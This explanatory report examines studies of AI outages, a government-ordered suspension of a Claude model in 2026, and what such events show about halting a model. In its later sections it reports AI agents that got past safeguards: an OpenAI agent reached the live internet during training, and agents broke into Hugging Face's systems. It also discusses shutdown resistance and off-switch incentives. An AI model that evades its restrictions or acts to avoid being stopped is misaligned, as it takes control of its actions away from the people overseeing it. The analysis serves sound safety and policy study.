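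Some Italians got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's country, and in the use of Tor, which hides where a request comes from. Searches don't show how many people succeeded, and many employers forbid such tools on work computers. Programmers could also legally use GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology and kept working in Italy. The study therefore measures the effect of losing one tool when people still had others.

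Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block over a much longer period, following 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. They counted each user's new projects, code changes and proposed changes each week, rather than whether the user was active on a given day. During the block, this total was 6.4% lower in Italy than it would otherwise have been, a drop of about 0.4 actions a week from an average of almost six. The total went back to its earlier level once ChatGPT returned. The rate at which programmers took up new programming languages fell by 8.4%.

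Bonabi and colleagues think the first study missed this effect because four days are too short for software, which goes through rounds of design, coding and testing. The difference in how the studies measure output may matter just as much. A programmer who makes three changes in a day instead of five counts as unaffected in Kreitmeir and Raschky's measure but not in Bonabi and colleagues'. The overall results can therefore both be right, but the results for beginners conflict. Bonabi and colleagues find that less experienced programmers lost the most output, while Kreitmeir and Raschky find that they gained. Beginners may have done better for a few days and then worse, but neither study tests this.

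Public holidays may have affected the longer study's results. Italy's national holiday on 25 April fell on a Tuesday in 2023, during the last week of the block, and many Italians probably took the Monday off as well. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for each country's official working days, but not for an extra day of leave. If a third of programmers took it, activity over the four weeks would fall by nearly 2%, a substantial part of the 6.4%. The comparison with Portuguese users cancels some of this effect because Portugal has a holiday on the same date, but France has none that day.

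If the 6.4% drop in output is real, the drop among people who used ChatGPT must have been larger, but GitHub's records don't show who they were. If a third of Italian programmers relied on it that spring, their output would have fallen by about 19% on average. If half did, it would have fallen by about 13%.

The block also affected financial analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues used software that detects AI-generated text to check whether analysts in Italy had stopped using AI. The analysts used it less during the block, and they issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This comparison is particularly good because any news about a company would have reached both groups. The missing forecasts are also more likely to have been lost than postponed, since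 a forecast is useless once the company has announced its earnings.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, concluded that generative AI had helped companies to be more productive and investors to process information. According to Xiaoxue He's summary, Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) found that the portfolios of private investors in Italy became more volatile during the block but performed no worse after adjusting for risk.

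### New code and running programs in 2025 and 2026

The evidence so far comes from 2023 and 2024, when far fewer people used these models. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 900 million in February 2026. People also use the models for more of their work now, so an outage today should do more damage. But users also have more rival models to switch to. User numbers alone are not enough to determine which of these changes matters more.

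The most recent outage study, Wu (2026) in *AIDA*, covers January 2025 to October 2026. Wu compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers and compared it with trading on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared, public record of transactions). Traders there write bots, which are programs that look for profitable trades, such as buying a currency on one exchange and selling it for more on another. The blockchain records when a trader installs a new bot and every trade the bot makes afterwards. Wu could therefore examine separately whether AI outages affected the writing of software and the operation of software that was already running.

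The number of traders who released a new trading program fell to 67% of its normal level on the day of an eight-hour outage. Two days later it was 66%, and on the third day it rebounded. Wu attributes the second dip to the time it takes to write and test a program. An outage during final testing delays a release planned for the same day, while an outage during writing delays one planned for a day or two later. The rebound also fits this explanation, since traders would then be finishing the programs the outage had interrupted. At least some of the work was therefore only postponed.

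The eight-hour figure comes from Wu's model, not from averaging outages of that length. The model assumes that each further hour of outage reduces releases by the same proportion, which works out at about 5%. The 709 outages at model developers that Wu considers relevant to programmers lasted about 3.6 hours on average. For an outage of that length, the model gives a fall in releases of about 17% on the first day.

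Bots that were already running kept trading normally. They have to react within milliseconds, so they can't wait several seconds for a hosted model to answer before each trade. But a support chatbot needs the model for every reply. If a company's programmers use AI to write ordinary software, an outage may delay the next version without affecting the current one.

The blockchain doesn't show which AI provider a trader used or whether the trader switched to another during an outage. As a check, Wu looked at other kinds of program that people install on Ethereum and found no fall, which suggests that Ethereum wasn't just quieter on outage days. People presumably use AI to write those programs too, so it is a little puzzling that only trading programs were affected, but many of the others may be routine copies that need no new code.

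### People who agree to work without AI

An experiment can measure more than trades and code changes, but it needs participants willing to go without AI, who are becoming harder to find. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies the capabilities of AI systems, had this problem when it tried to repeat an experiment with experienced programmers. In both rounds, the programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In the first round, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

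The second round began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. More people than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those asked, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

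These refusals make the measured benefit of AI too small, because the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, five take two hours each and five take nine, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the programmer withholds three of the tasks that AI speeds up most, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 49 with it, a saving of only 30%.

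METR's raw results were a time saving of 18% for programmers from the first round and 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates a speedup of about 20%, but under assumptions chosen to favour a high figure.

The refusals are evidence of dependence on AI, but they are easy to overstate. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some people would have turned the study down anyway. Refusing also shows only that someone would rather not work without AI for that pay. One participant compared working without it to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber, but people with that preference can still work without AI and would if they had no alternative. Outages avoid this problem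 because the people affected cannot opt out.

Other researchers paid people to stop using AI altogether. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned 306 participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants, so participants could not switch to Claude or Gemini as they could have in most outages.

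The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they worked each day, but this doesn't show that they got as much done. Those who went without AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. Some said they asked friends or colleagues the questions they would normally have asked an AI. The study accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which would have excluded anybody who badly needed it for work.

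*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a much smaller study of ten heavy users in South Korea, most of them students, who were asked to go without language models for four working days and keep a diary. The participants put off some tasks, gave up on others and accepted lower standards in their writing. One changed her schedule or worked overtime because finding material took so much longer. They also felt that they understood their work better and that it was more their own.

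The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it can't establish how common these effects are. Asking participants to write an entry whenever they wanted to use a model probably also made them notice its absence more. But the diaries show how losing a model can affect people's work without reducing their hours, because the work may be later, worse or not done. They also show that people choose when to go without a model. One student said she would not have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Another had put off some tasks and planned to start them now that the study was over.

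How people fare without a model may depend on what they learned while they had it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) of customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months. When it went down, they kept working at their faster pace, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. Bonabi and colleagues cite an experiment with the opposite result. Bastani and colleagues (2024) let some learners practise with a language model, and these learners later did significantly worse on an exam without it than those who had never had it.

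## The deliberate worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic deliberately suspended Claude Fable 5 for customers worldwide, three days after releasing it, and the model stayed off for about 18 days. By contrast, outages usually end within hours, and Italy's block of ChatGPT left the model running everywhere else. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained the suspension the evening it began, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account when the suspension ended.

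### Why Anthropic stopped it for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a licence. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).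 Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 about emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that foreign military intelligence might use, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Under US export law, giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled product counts as an export to that person's home country. The law firm Steptoe explains that this is called a "deemed export". The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody, including Americans, although the order did not require that.

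Anthropic complied but disputed the reason. When it tested weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the suspension removed very little of the ability that had worried the government, because anyone could get the same help from a model that was still running.

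Few people had to approve the decision. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

This was the first time a government's intervention led to the worldwide suspension of general access to a model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls it the first without limiting the claim to worldwide suspensions, but Italy's regulator had caused a suspension in Italy three years earlier.

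### How quickly the model stopped

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, ran a script that sent the word "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute to find out exactly when he would lose access (Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The sequence below, in Eastern time, comes from his log and the companies' notices.

| Time on 12 June | Event |
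|---|---|
| 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic announces the suspension on its status page |
| 9:01 pm | Willison can still use Fable 5 in the Claude app and Claude Code |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:58 pm | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
| 9:59 pm | Anthropic's API refuses the script's next request |

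Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 four hours and 38 minutes after receiving the order, and has not explained how it spent that time. It presumably spent some of it reading the letter, taking legal advice and deciding that a partial block was impossible, so the technical work may have been much quicker.

In the outages described earlier, users usually noticed a failure before the company announced it, but here the announcement came 69 minutes before Willison lost access. The delay may have let some agents finish their tasks, whether or not Anthropic intended it. Willison tested only his own account, so other customers may have lost the model earlier or later.

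Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access on Bedrock "for all users in all regions", according to the notice preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). The notice came 33 minutes before Willison's script failed, so Amazon's copy and Anthropic's own probably stopped within an hour or so of each other. Outsiders can't tell which stopped first because Amazon did not publish when requests on Bedrock began to fail.

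Anthropic later promised to re-enable Fable 5 on Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so it had stopped there too, but neither company seems to have published when. GitHub removed the model from every version of its coding assistant on 12 June, according to an editor's note that GitHub (2026) added to its announcement of the model's arrival.

### What customers saw

Willison's script received a 404 error, which normally means that the requested resource does not exist. The accompanying message contained Fable 5's name, a recommendation to use Opus 4.8 instead and a link to Anthropic's statement, so a developer who read it could tell that this was not an ordinary fault.

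The error code also matters for unattended software, because retrying a request for a model that its developer has withdrawn is pointless. *I Checked Why Claude Fable 5 Was Suspended 4 Days After Launch*, by tokenmixai, advised developers to stop retries for this kind of error and send the work to Opus 4.8. The advice is sound, although it also promotes the gateway sold by the writer's employer.

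People who reached Fable 5 through another company could get a vaguer explanation. LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* reports that the gateway closed both of its routes to the model, through Anthropic and through Bedrock. Requests returned code 410, meaning that something has been removed, and the gateway's software stopped choosing Fable 5 as a fallback. The undated notice gives "a usage-policy matter" with Anthropic as the reason and doesn't mention the government. It presumably concerns the June suspension, but a customer could easily have concluded that the gateway had broken Anthropic's rules.

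Anthropic rated the suspension "Minor" on its status page, according to the copy in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Eleven days later it rated an 85-minute failure of several models critical. The ratings make sense as a measure of how much of the service was working, because customers could still use every other Claude model during the suspension. But a search of the status pages for major incidents would miss the longest withdrawal of a Claude model recorded there.

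At 10:03 pm, four minutes after Willison's access ended, Anthropic logged elevated errors on Opus 4.8, the model it was recommending as the replacement. The log, copied by IsDown (2026), gives no cause. The timing suggests that a rush of redirected requests may have overloaded Opus 4.8, but it may be a coincidence, because the same log lists errors on Opus 4.8 on two more days of the following week, when there was no new suspension.

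### What broke and what kept working

The suspension of Fable 5 was a poor test of dependence because hardly anyone had had time to depend on the model. GitHub was still rolling it out gradually in Copilot when the order came. On business and enterprise plans it was off by default, and an administrator who wanted to switch it on had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days, which it did not do with its other models in Copilot. A cautious company could have spent the three days the model was available deciding whether to allow it.

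Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". That figure must refer to how many people could have used Fable 5 or Anthropic's products generally, and it can't show how many had built work around the model in three days. Anthropic did not publish usage figures for Fable 5.

Switching to Opus 4.8 was also easy. A customer could keep the same Anthropic account, software and probably most prompts, and change only the model's name. By tokenmixai's figures, Opus 4.8 cost half as much per unit of text as Fable 5. It was less capable, and some difficult tasks will have come out worse or needed more attempts, but nobody appears to have measured this.

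Some products still broke. Netlify, a company that hosts websites, offers its customers a gateway to several AI models. In a notice included in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify confirmed that requests to Fable 5 were failing. It posted the notice in the early morning on the American east coast, about six and a half hours after Willison was cut off. Two days later it marked the incident as resolved, though the model was still unavailable everywhere, presumably meaning that its engineers had nothing left to do.

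Companies have published few accounts of how they rerouted work themselves, and most come from firms that resell access to models. The most detailed account is still Mykola Kondratiuk's test of his own workflow. His difficulties came from switching to another developer's model, so someone who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have been less likely to run into them.

Larger companies had to find out where they were using Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some software automatically adopts the newest model, so a firm could have been sending work to Fable 5 without anyone having chosen it. The law firm advised readers to search their internal tools, sales systems and coding environments for such connections, and to disable or reroute them. It added that a substitute model might need approval under a company's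 own rules or its promises to customers. At a bank, that approval could take much longer than the minute needed to change the model's name.

Nick DeCourcy, a consultant on Microsoft's office software, thought it mattered little that Microsoft's Copilot had lost Fable 5. According to HubSite 365's *M365 Copilot* (2026), he believes companies gain more from connecting an assistant properly to their own information than from having the most advanced model. That is plausible for summarising meetings and drafting emails, but less convincing for the long programming tasks Anthropic built Fable 5 to do.

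At least one customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. The company, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a judge to strike the order down, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers. The lawsuit shows that the company cared about access, but not that it lost much work, because a firm may also sue over the principle or from fear of another order.

The loss was probably more serious for the users of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so its partners had no equal substitute. Security experts led by Alex Stamos urged the government in an open letter to lift the controls. Steptoe quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". These partners had also had the new model for only three days, but they were using it to find weaknesses before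 attackers did, and a delay of weeks can matter for that.

### How access came back

The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore that model to some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version of the model with stronger safeguards, so Mythos 5 came back first.

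*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, on 30 June that the company no longer needed a licence for either model. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own app, coding tools and API. Bove (2026) confirmed that day, in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, that people worldwide could use it again.

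Some websites give an earlier date. Tech Jack Solutions reported that access returned on 18 June with identity checks and blocks based on nationality, but noted that its link to Anthropic's supposed announcement was broken and that nobody had independently confirmed the restoration. Anthropic's account contradicts the report, as does AI Pulse's *Claude Fable 5 Status*, which tested the model every five minutes through Anthropic's API and a gateway called OpenRouter. A copy of that page from 20 June still lists Fable 5 as suspended.

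Anthropic promised to restore the cloud copies "as quickly as possible", which suggests they would return after its own service. Amazon's copy returned very quickly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a successful request at 3:50 pm in Japan on 1 July (2:50 am in New York). Bedrock's catalogue listed the model as active in five regions, up from two on 10 June. Only one of the three ways of reaching it worked. Requests through Amazon's worldwide address produced errors, and a third route returned a message that the model did not exist.

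GitHub re-enabled Fable 5 in Copilot the same day, according to a copy of its announcement preserved by TraeAI (2026). Google took longer to restore access. When Google Cloud announced Claude Sonnet 5, which arrived on 30 June according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), it added that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers of all three clouds had access soon after 1 July, but gives no dates for Google or Microsoft.

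Anthropic changed the service slightly when it restored it, adding a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier succeeds in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic questions about biology. A researcher who compared people's work before and after the suspension would therefore be comparing two versions of the service.

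### The suspension beside an outage

OpenAI's outage of 11 December 2024 is a useful comparison because it took down all of the company's main products at once.

| | Outage of December 2024 | Suspension of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped it | Nobody on purpose; OpenAI's own software change caused it | Anthropic, to comply with a government order |
| Scope | ChatGPT, Sora and the API | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers |
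| Duration | Over four hours | About 18 days for Fable 5 |
| Substitutes | Other companies' models | Other Claude models, and other companies' models |
| Who could end it | OpenAI's engineers | The Commerce Department, or possibly a court |
| Weights | Remained in storage | Remained in storage, and Anthropic almost certainly kept using them |

The outage was shorter but left people fewer alternatives. Someone who had built a product on OpenAI's API lost every OpenAI model that afternoon and had to go to a competitor or wait. Fable 5's users could switch to Opus 4.8 within seconds if they were content with it, but waiting was a much worse plan for them because they did not know when Fable 5 would return. Neither event shows how customers would have coped with an 18-day outage of all Claude models, which would have combined both difficulties.

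In December 2024 OpenAI wanted to restore its service but could not. Anthropic also wanted to restore Fable 5, and said so in its first statement. It could presumably have switched the model back on at any time, but the threat of prosecution stopped it. Its engineers spent the two weeks on the new classifier, which was intended to persuade officials rather than to repair a fault.

Customers lost all access to Fable 5, but a small number of people at Anthropic and in the government probably kept theirs. Anthropic never reported deleting the weights, and some copies of the model must have kept running, because the company could hardly have measured how well its new classifier worked without sending requests to Fable 5 and checking the answers. Government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards. The order restricted foreign nationals' access, so Anthropic's American staff could presumably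 keep using the model throughout.

### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In September OpenAI stopped some of its work without a government order, after an incident on 20 September during the training of a new model. The model was acting as an agent, searching for information about the writer of a blog post. It was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a way to reach the live internet through the system that looks up network addresses, and used it to send questions to another company's chatbot.

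OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Tool use lets a model do things such as run code or search the web. OpenAI set no date for ending the pause. It would first confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more security tests. It also decided never to resume training the model that had caused the incident.

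OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts it as the second halt to the company's development work in three months. The first came after a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July. OpenAI expects to have to pause again as other problems emerge.

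Customers were probably not affected. Taken literally, a pause on all inference with tools would have stopped ChatGPT from searching the web with OpenAI's best model, and hundreds of millions of people could have noticed, but the news coverage was about training. OpenAI's description of its summer pause also supports a narrower reading, since that pause stopped inference in its research clusters, the machines it uses to develop and test models. The September wording most likely refers to the same kind of work. If so, the pause disrupted OpenAI's research and release schedule but provides no evidence about whether users could do without a model.

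The OpenAI incident gives some evidence of how quickly a company can stop its own agent. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically when the monitoring system raised an alert, but the run continued. Staff were then unsure whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

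## What outages can and cannot show about halting a model

Deliberate halts like the suspension of Fable 5 are rare, so people may look to the more common outages to predict how a halt would go. Outages seem to support two opposite predictions. If one bad settings change can take ChatGPT away from most of its users, stopping a dangerous model should be easy. But if those users then struggle to work, no government will want to stop a model for long.

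### The hopeful argument

The optimistic prediction depends on five premises:

1. A single cause can stop a hosted model for nearly everyone.
2. An operator can do on purpose what a fault does by accident.
3. Stopping the service stops the model.
4. The operator can keep the model stopped.
5. The stop would work even against a system that acted to avoid it.

Halting a model that does nothing to keep itself running, such as one that criminals use to plan attacks, requires only the first four. The fifth matters if the model might resist being halted.

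Outages are good evidence that one cause can stop a company's own service. A single program did this at OpenAI in December 2024, and a fault in the identity check did it at Anthropic in April 2026. To halt a model, an operator needs only one dependable way to stop everything and can choose it in advance, so it hardly matters that many outages are only partial. The identity check is an obvious candidate, since every customer's request has to pass it.

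This evidence may go out of date as engineers repair the weaknesses that outages reveal. After its December 2024 outage, OpenAI promised to separate its data plane from its control plane and to build emergency access to overloaded clusters. The separation would let models keep running when administrators lose control of a cluster, which makes an accidental stop less likely but could make a deliberate one harder. Emergency access would help administrators halt a model by giving them a way to send the order.

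Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 shows better than any outage that an operator can stop a model on purpose. It was also more precise than a fault, since the other Claude models kept running. Copying the April login fault would have cut off Anthropic's direct customers from all of them. But an operator needs working controls to stop only one model, and the lockout of December 2024 shows that a fault can leave an operator without them. A company might therefore find it hardest to halt one model when its systems are already failing.

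A fault also stops a model without anyone deciding to stop it, so no outage tests how quickly people would decide to halt one. OpenAI's staff hesitated over that decision in the training incident of September 2026.

### Copies outside the service

Stopping a service stops the model only if no copies are running elsewhere. There are three kinds of copy to consider.

| Where the copy runs | Who can stop it | What happened with Fable 5 |
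|---|---|---|
| Inside the developer | The developer | Some copies almost certainly kept running |
| At a cloud company | The cloud company, usually at the developer's request | Amazon revoked access when Anthropic asked |
| On machines of people who downloaded the weights | Each of those people | Does not apply, because the weights were not public |

Developers run their own models internally for research, testing and programming. Those copies don't have to use the public login or website, so they may keep working when customers see an error. Leaving them on may be acceptable if the danger is that customers will misuse the model, but not if the danger comes from the model itself. The model in OpenAI's September incident was still in training and had no customers, so closing the public service would not have stopped it.

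In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) distinguish three activities that authorities may need to restrict: training, inference and post-training, which is further training of a model that already works. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. An outage of a public service mostly interrupts inference, and only for outsiders. The developer may continue training a more capable model throughout.

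The cloud copies of Fable 5 stopped because other companies cooperated. All of those companies are American, and an American government order prompted the request to halt the copies. Cooperation would be less certain if a host were in a country whose government opposed the halt. Outsiders can check whether a cloud copy has stopped by sending it a prompt, but they have no similar way to check an internal copy.

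If anyone can download a model's weights, stopping the developer's service does not stop the model. A company running the model on its own machines can keep using it when the developer's API fails, or even if the developer closes the API permanently. Outages at such a developer therefore cannot show whether anyone could stop the model.

Barnett and his co-authors call it "relatively technically straightforward" for governments to shut down an AI system in an emergency if it is running only in data centres. They are unsure that anyone could stop a system that has spread widely across personal computers. They suggest research into cyber weapons, electromagnetic pulse weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and shutting down parts of the electrical grid. Any of these would probably shut down far more than the AI system.

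The hardware that large models need may also help governments somewhat in halting downloadable ones. A very large model needs many specialised chips, so few people could run one at home, and inspectors could concentrate on the places with enough chips. This helps less with small models, or if better methods let a dangerous model run on cheaper machines.

Barnett and colleagues also rate how ready each measure is. They see no technological obstacle to restricting the release of weights or limiting model access to selected users. They think that protecting weights from theft still needs significant work, and that models able to run only on particular hardware don't yet exist even as working prototypes. The measures that are ready must be applied before release, because they can't recall weights that people already have.

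### Keeping the model stopped

Outages provide little evidence about keeping a model halted, because everyone involved in an outage is trying to end it. They do show how much software exists to bring a model back. Kubernetes restarts programs that crash, and gateways try another host. On 25 July 2026, an automated deployment at OpenAI reinstalled a faulty configuration that engineers had removed and thought they had blocked. During a halt, a similar program might reload the model because its instructions still list the model as one that should be running.

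Anthropic kept Fable 5 off for about 18 days under the threat of prosecution. That was a fairly easy case, since one developer controlled the weights and customers could use a similar model. To maintain a halt on many developers' models, authorities would have to find out whether anyone was secretly running or training one.

Barnett and colleagues describe a plan called "Last-minute Wake-up", which assumes that governments act only after AI has become very advanced and done substantial harm. Governments first deal with the emergency, then monitor the world's AI chips to limit further training, and perhaps inference too. The emergency shutdown may look like an outage to users, but an outage involves no such monitoring. Barnett and colleagues rate regular inspections of data centres as technically ready, and chips that can verify their own location or enforce rules on their use as far from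 ready. These ratings are preliminary and concern only the technology, so a "high" rating doesn't mean that rival governments would let inspectors in.

Research makes a halt harder to maintain over time. If new methods halve the computing power needed to train a dangerous model every year, a limit set today must be eight times stricter after three years to give the same protection. The plan therefore also restricts some research, and enforcing that restriction requires much more intrusive supervision than turning off a service.

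### A system that acts to avoid being stopped

Outages provide no evidence about whether a more capable model would resist being halted. None of them involved a model trying to keep running, so the record would look the same either way.

The question is older than hosted models. In a BBC radio talk in 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned this only as a concession, and said that even then people should feel greatly humbled as a species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, concludes that Turing put little faith in the idea. That sentence alone isn't enough to show this, but Russell is probably right, because in another talk from about the same time Turing said he expected machines to take control at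 some stage.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, points out that even a system with no will or plans can be hard to switch off, and asks where the off switch for the internet is. Outages are relevant to this point. A model hosted by one company is much easier to stop than the internet, but each additional host or downloaded copy makes it harder to stop. Bostrom adds that a superintelligent agent (one far more capable than people) could foresee an attempt to switch it off and take precautions. Outages have no bearing on that claim, because an accidental fault, such as one in a routing table, cannot be foreseen and planned against in the same way.

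In Russell's version of the argument, a machine that pursues an objective will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, whatever the objective is and even if it does not fear death. He compares "just" switching off a superintelligent machine to beating the Go program AlphaGo by "just" putting stones on the right squares. The argument is strong for a machine that is both extremely capable and certain of its objective. Russell has also helped to show how a different design might avoid the problem.

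Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, describe a robot that wants what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the human, with zero for being switched off, and let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. The robot's incentive to wait is

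Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over what the robot thinks possible. The incentive is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10.

| What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|
| The robot acts at once | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| It switches itself off | 0 |
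| It waits for a human who always decides correctly | 6 |
| It waits for a human who decides correctly 55% of the time | 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5 |
| It waits, and a random fault stops it half the time | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

If the human never makes mistakes, Δ is 6 − 2 = 4, so the robot prefers to leave its off switch alone. With these numbers, it still prefers this if the human is right more than 60% of the time. A robot that is certain the action is good has no reason to leave the switch alone. If it knows the action is worth 2 and expects the human to wrongly stop it one time in ten, waiting is worth only 1.8.

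A human who decides well stops only bad actions, but a random fault, such as lightning in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, stops good and bad actions alike. A robot could therefore accept a human's decision to switch it off and still try to protect itself from outages. Whether a real AI agent moved its work to another server during an outage or did nothing during a hundred outages, its behavior would not prove how it would respond to a deliberate halt. But a backup made to protect against random faults would also survive a deliberate stop, so an agent could make a halt harder even if its motive were harmless.

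*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) argues that the original analysis was incomplete as game theory, and recasts it as a game in which one player must infer what the other knows from the other's moves. Both versions describe an idealised robot, and it is unclear how closely a trained language model resembles it. Only experiments that give a model a real chance to interfere with its own shutdown could test the premise directly. OpenAI's September incident comes somewhat closer to such a test than an outage does, because the agent got around a restriction on its internet access. But it did so to finish its task, and OpenAI did not report that it tried to prevent anyone from stopping it.

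### The worried argument

The pessimistic prediction has a shorter chain of reasoning:

1. Short outages already disrupt people's work.
2. People rely on models more each year.
3. A long halt would therefore cost far more than any outage so far.
4. The cost would be so high that nobody would order the halt, or keep it going.

Bostrom said in a TED talk that switching off a dangerous computer is "not necessarily so easy to do if we've grown dependent on the system", according to IBTimes UK's *AI expert Nick Bostrom*.

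The measured disruption is fairly small. Retail trading fell by about 6% during ChatGPT outages, and the two studies of Italian programmers differ on whether total output fell. The effect on regular users was probably larger, but nothing measured so far suggests that a few hours without a model does lasting damage to an economy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why reliance on AI might keep growing even if many people would prefer it not to. A company that insists on close human supervision may lose business to a competitor that lets AI make faster decisions. Companies and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which the paper calls "anticipatory disinvestment". For example, a law firm might stop teaching junior lawyers to draft contracts several years before a model can do it well. If the model failed the next year,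 senior lawyers could do the drafting, but if it failed fifteen years later, many of them would have retired.

Today's outages may understate how disruptive a future halt would be. Most people who lose access to a model now learned their jobs without one, so they can return to older methods, though perhaps slowly. Their losses during an outage can't show how a generation that learned its work with AI would manage.

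Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They imagine states that depend mainly on taxes on AI profits rather than on people's work. If such a state ordered a long halt, it would lose much of its income when it needed money to help people who had lost access. Reliance on AI could therefore weaken a society's willingness to halt a model as well as its ability to cope with a halt.

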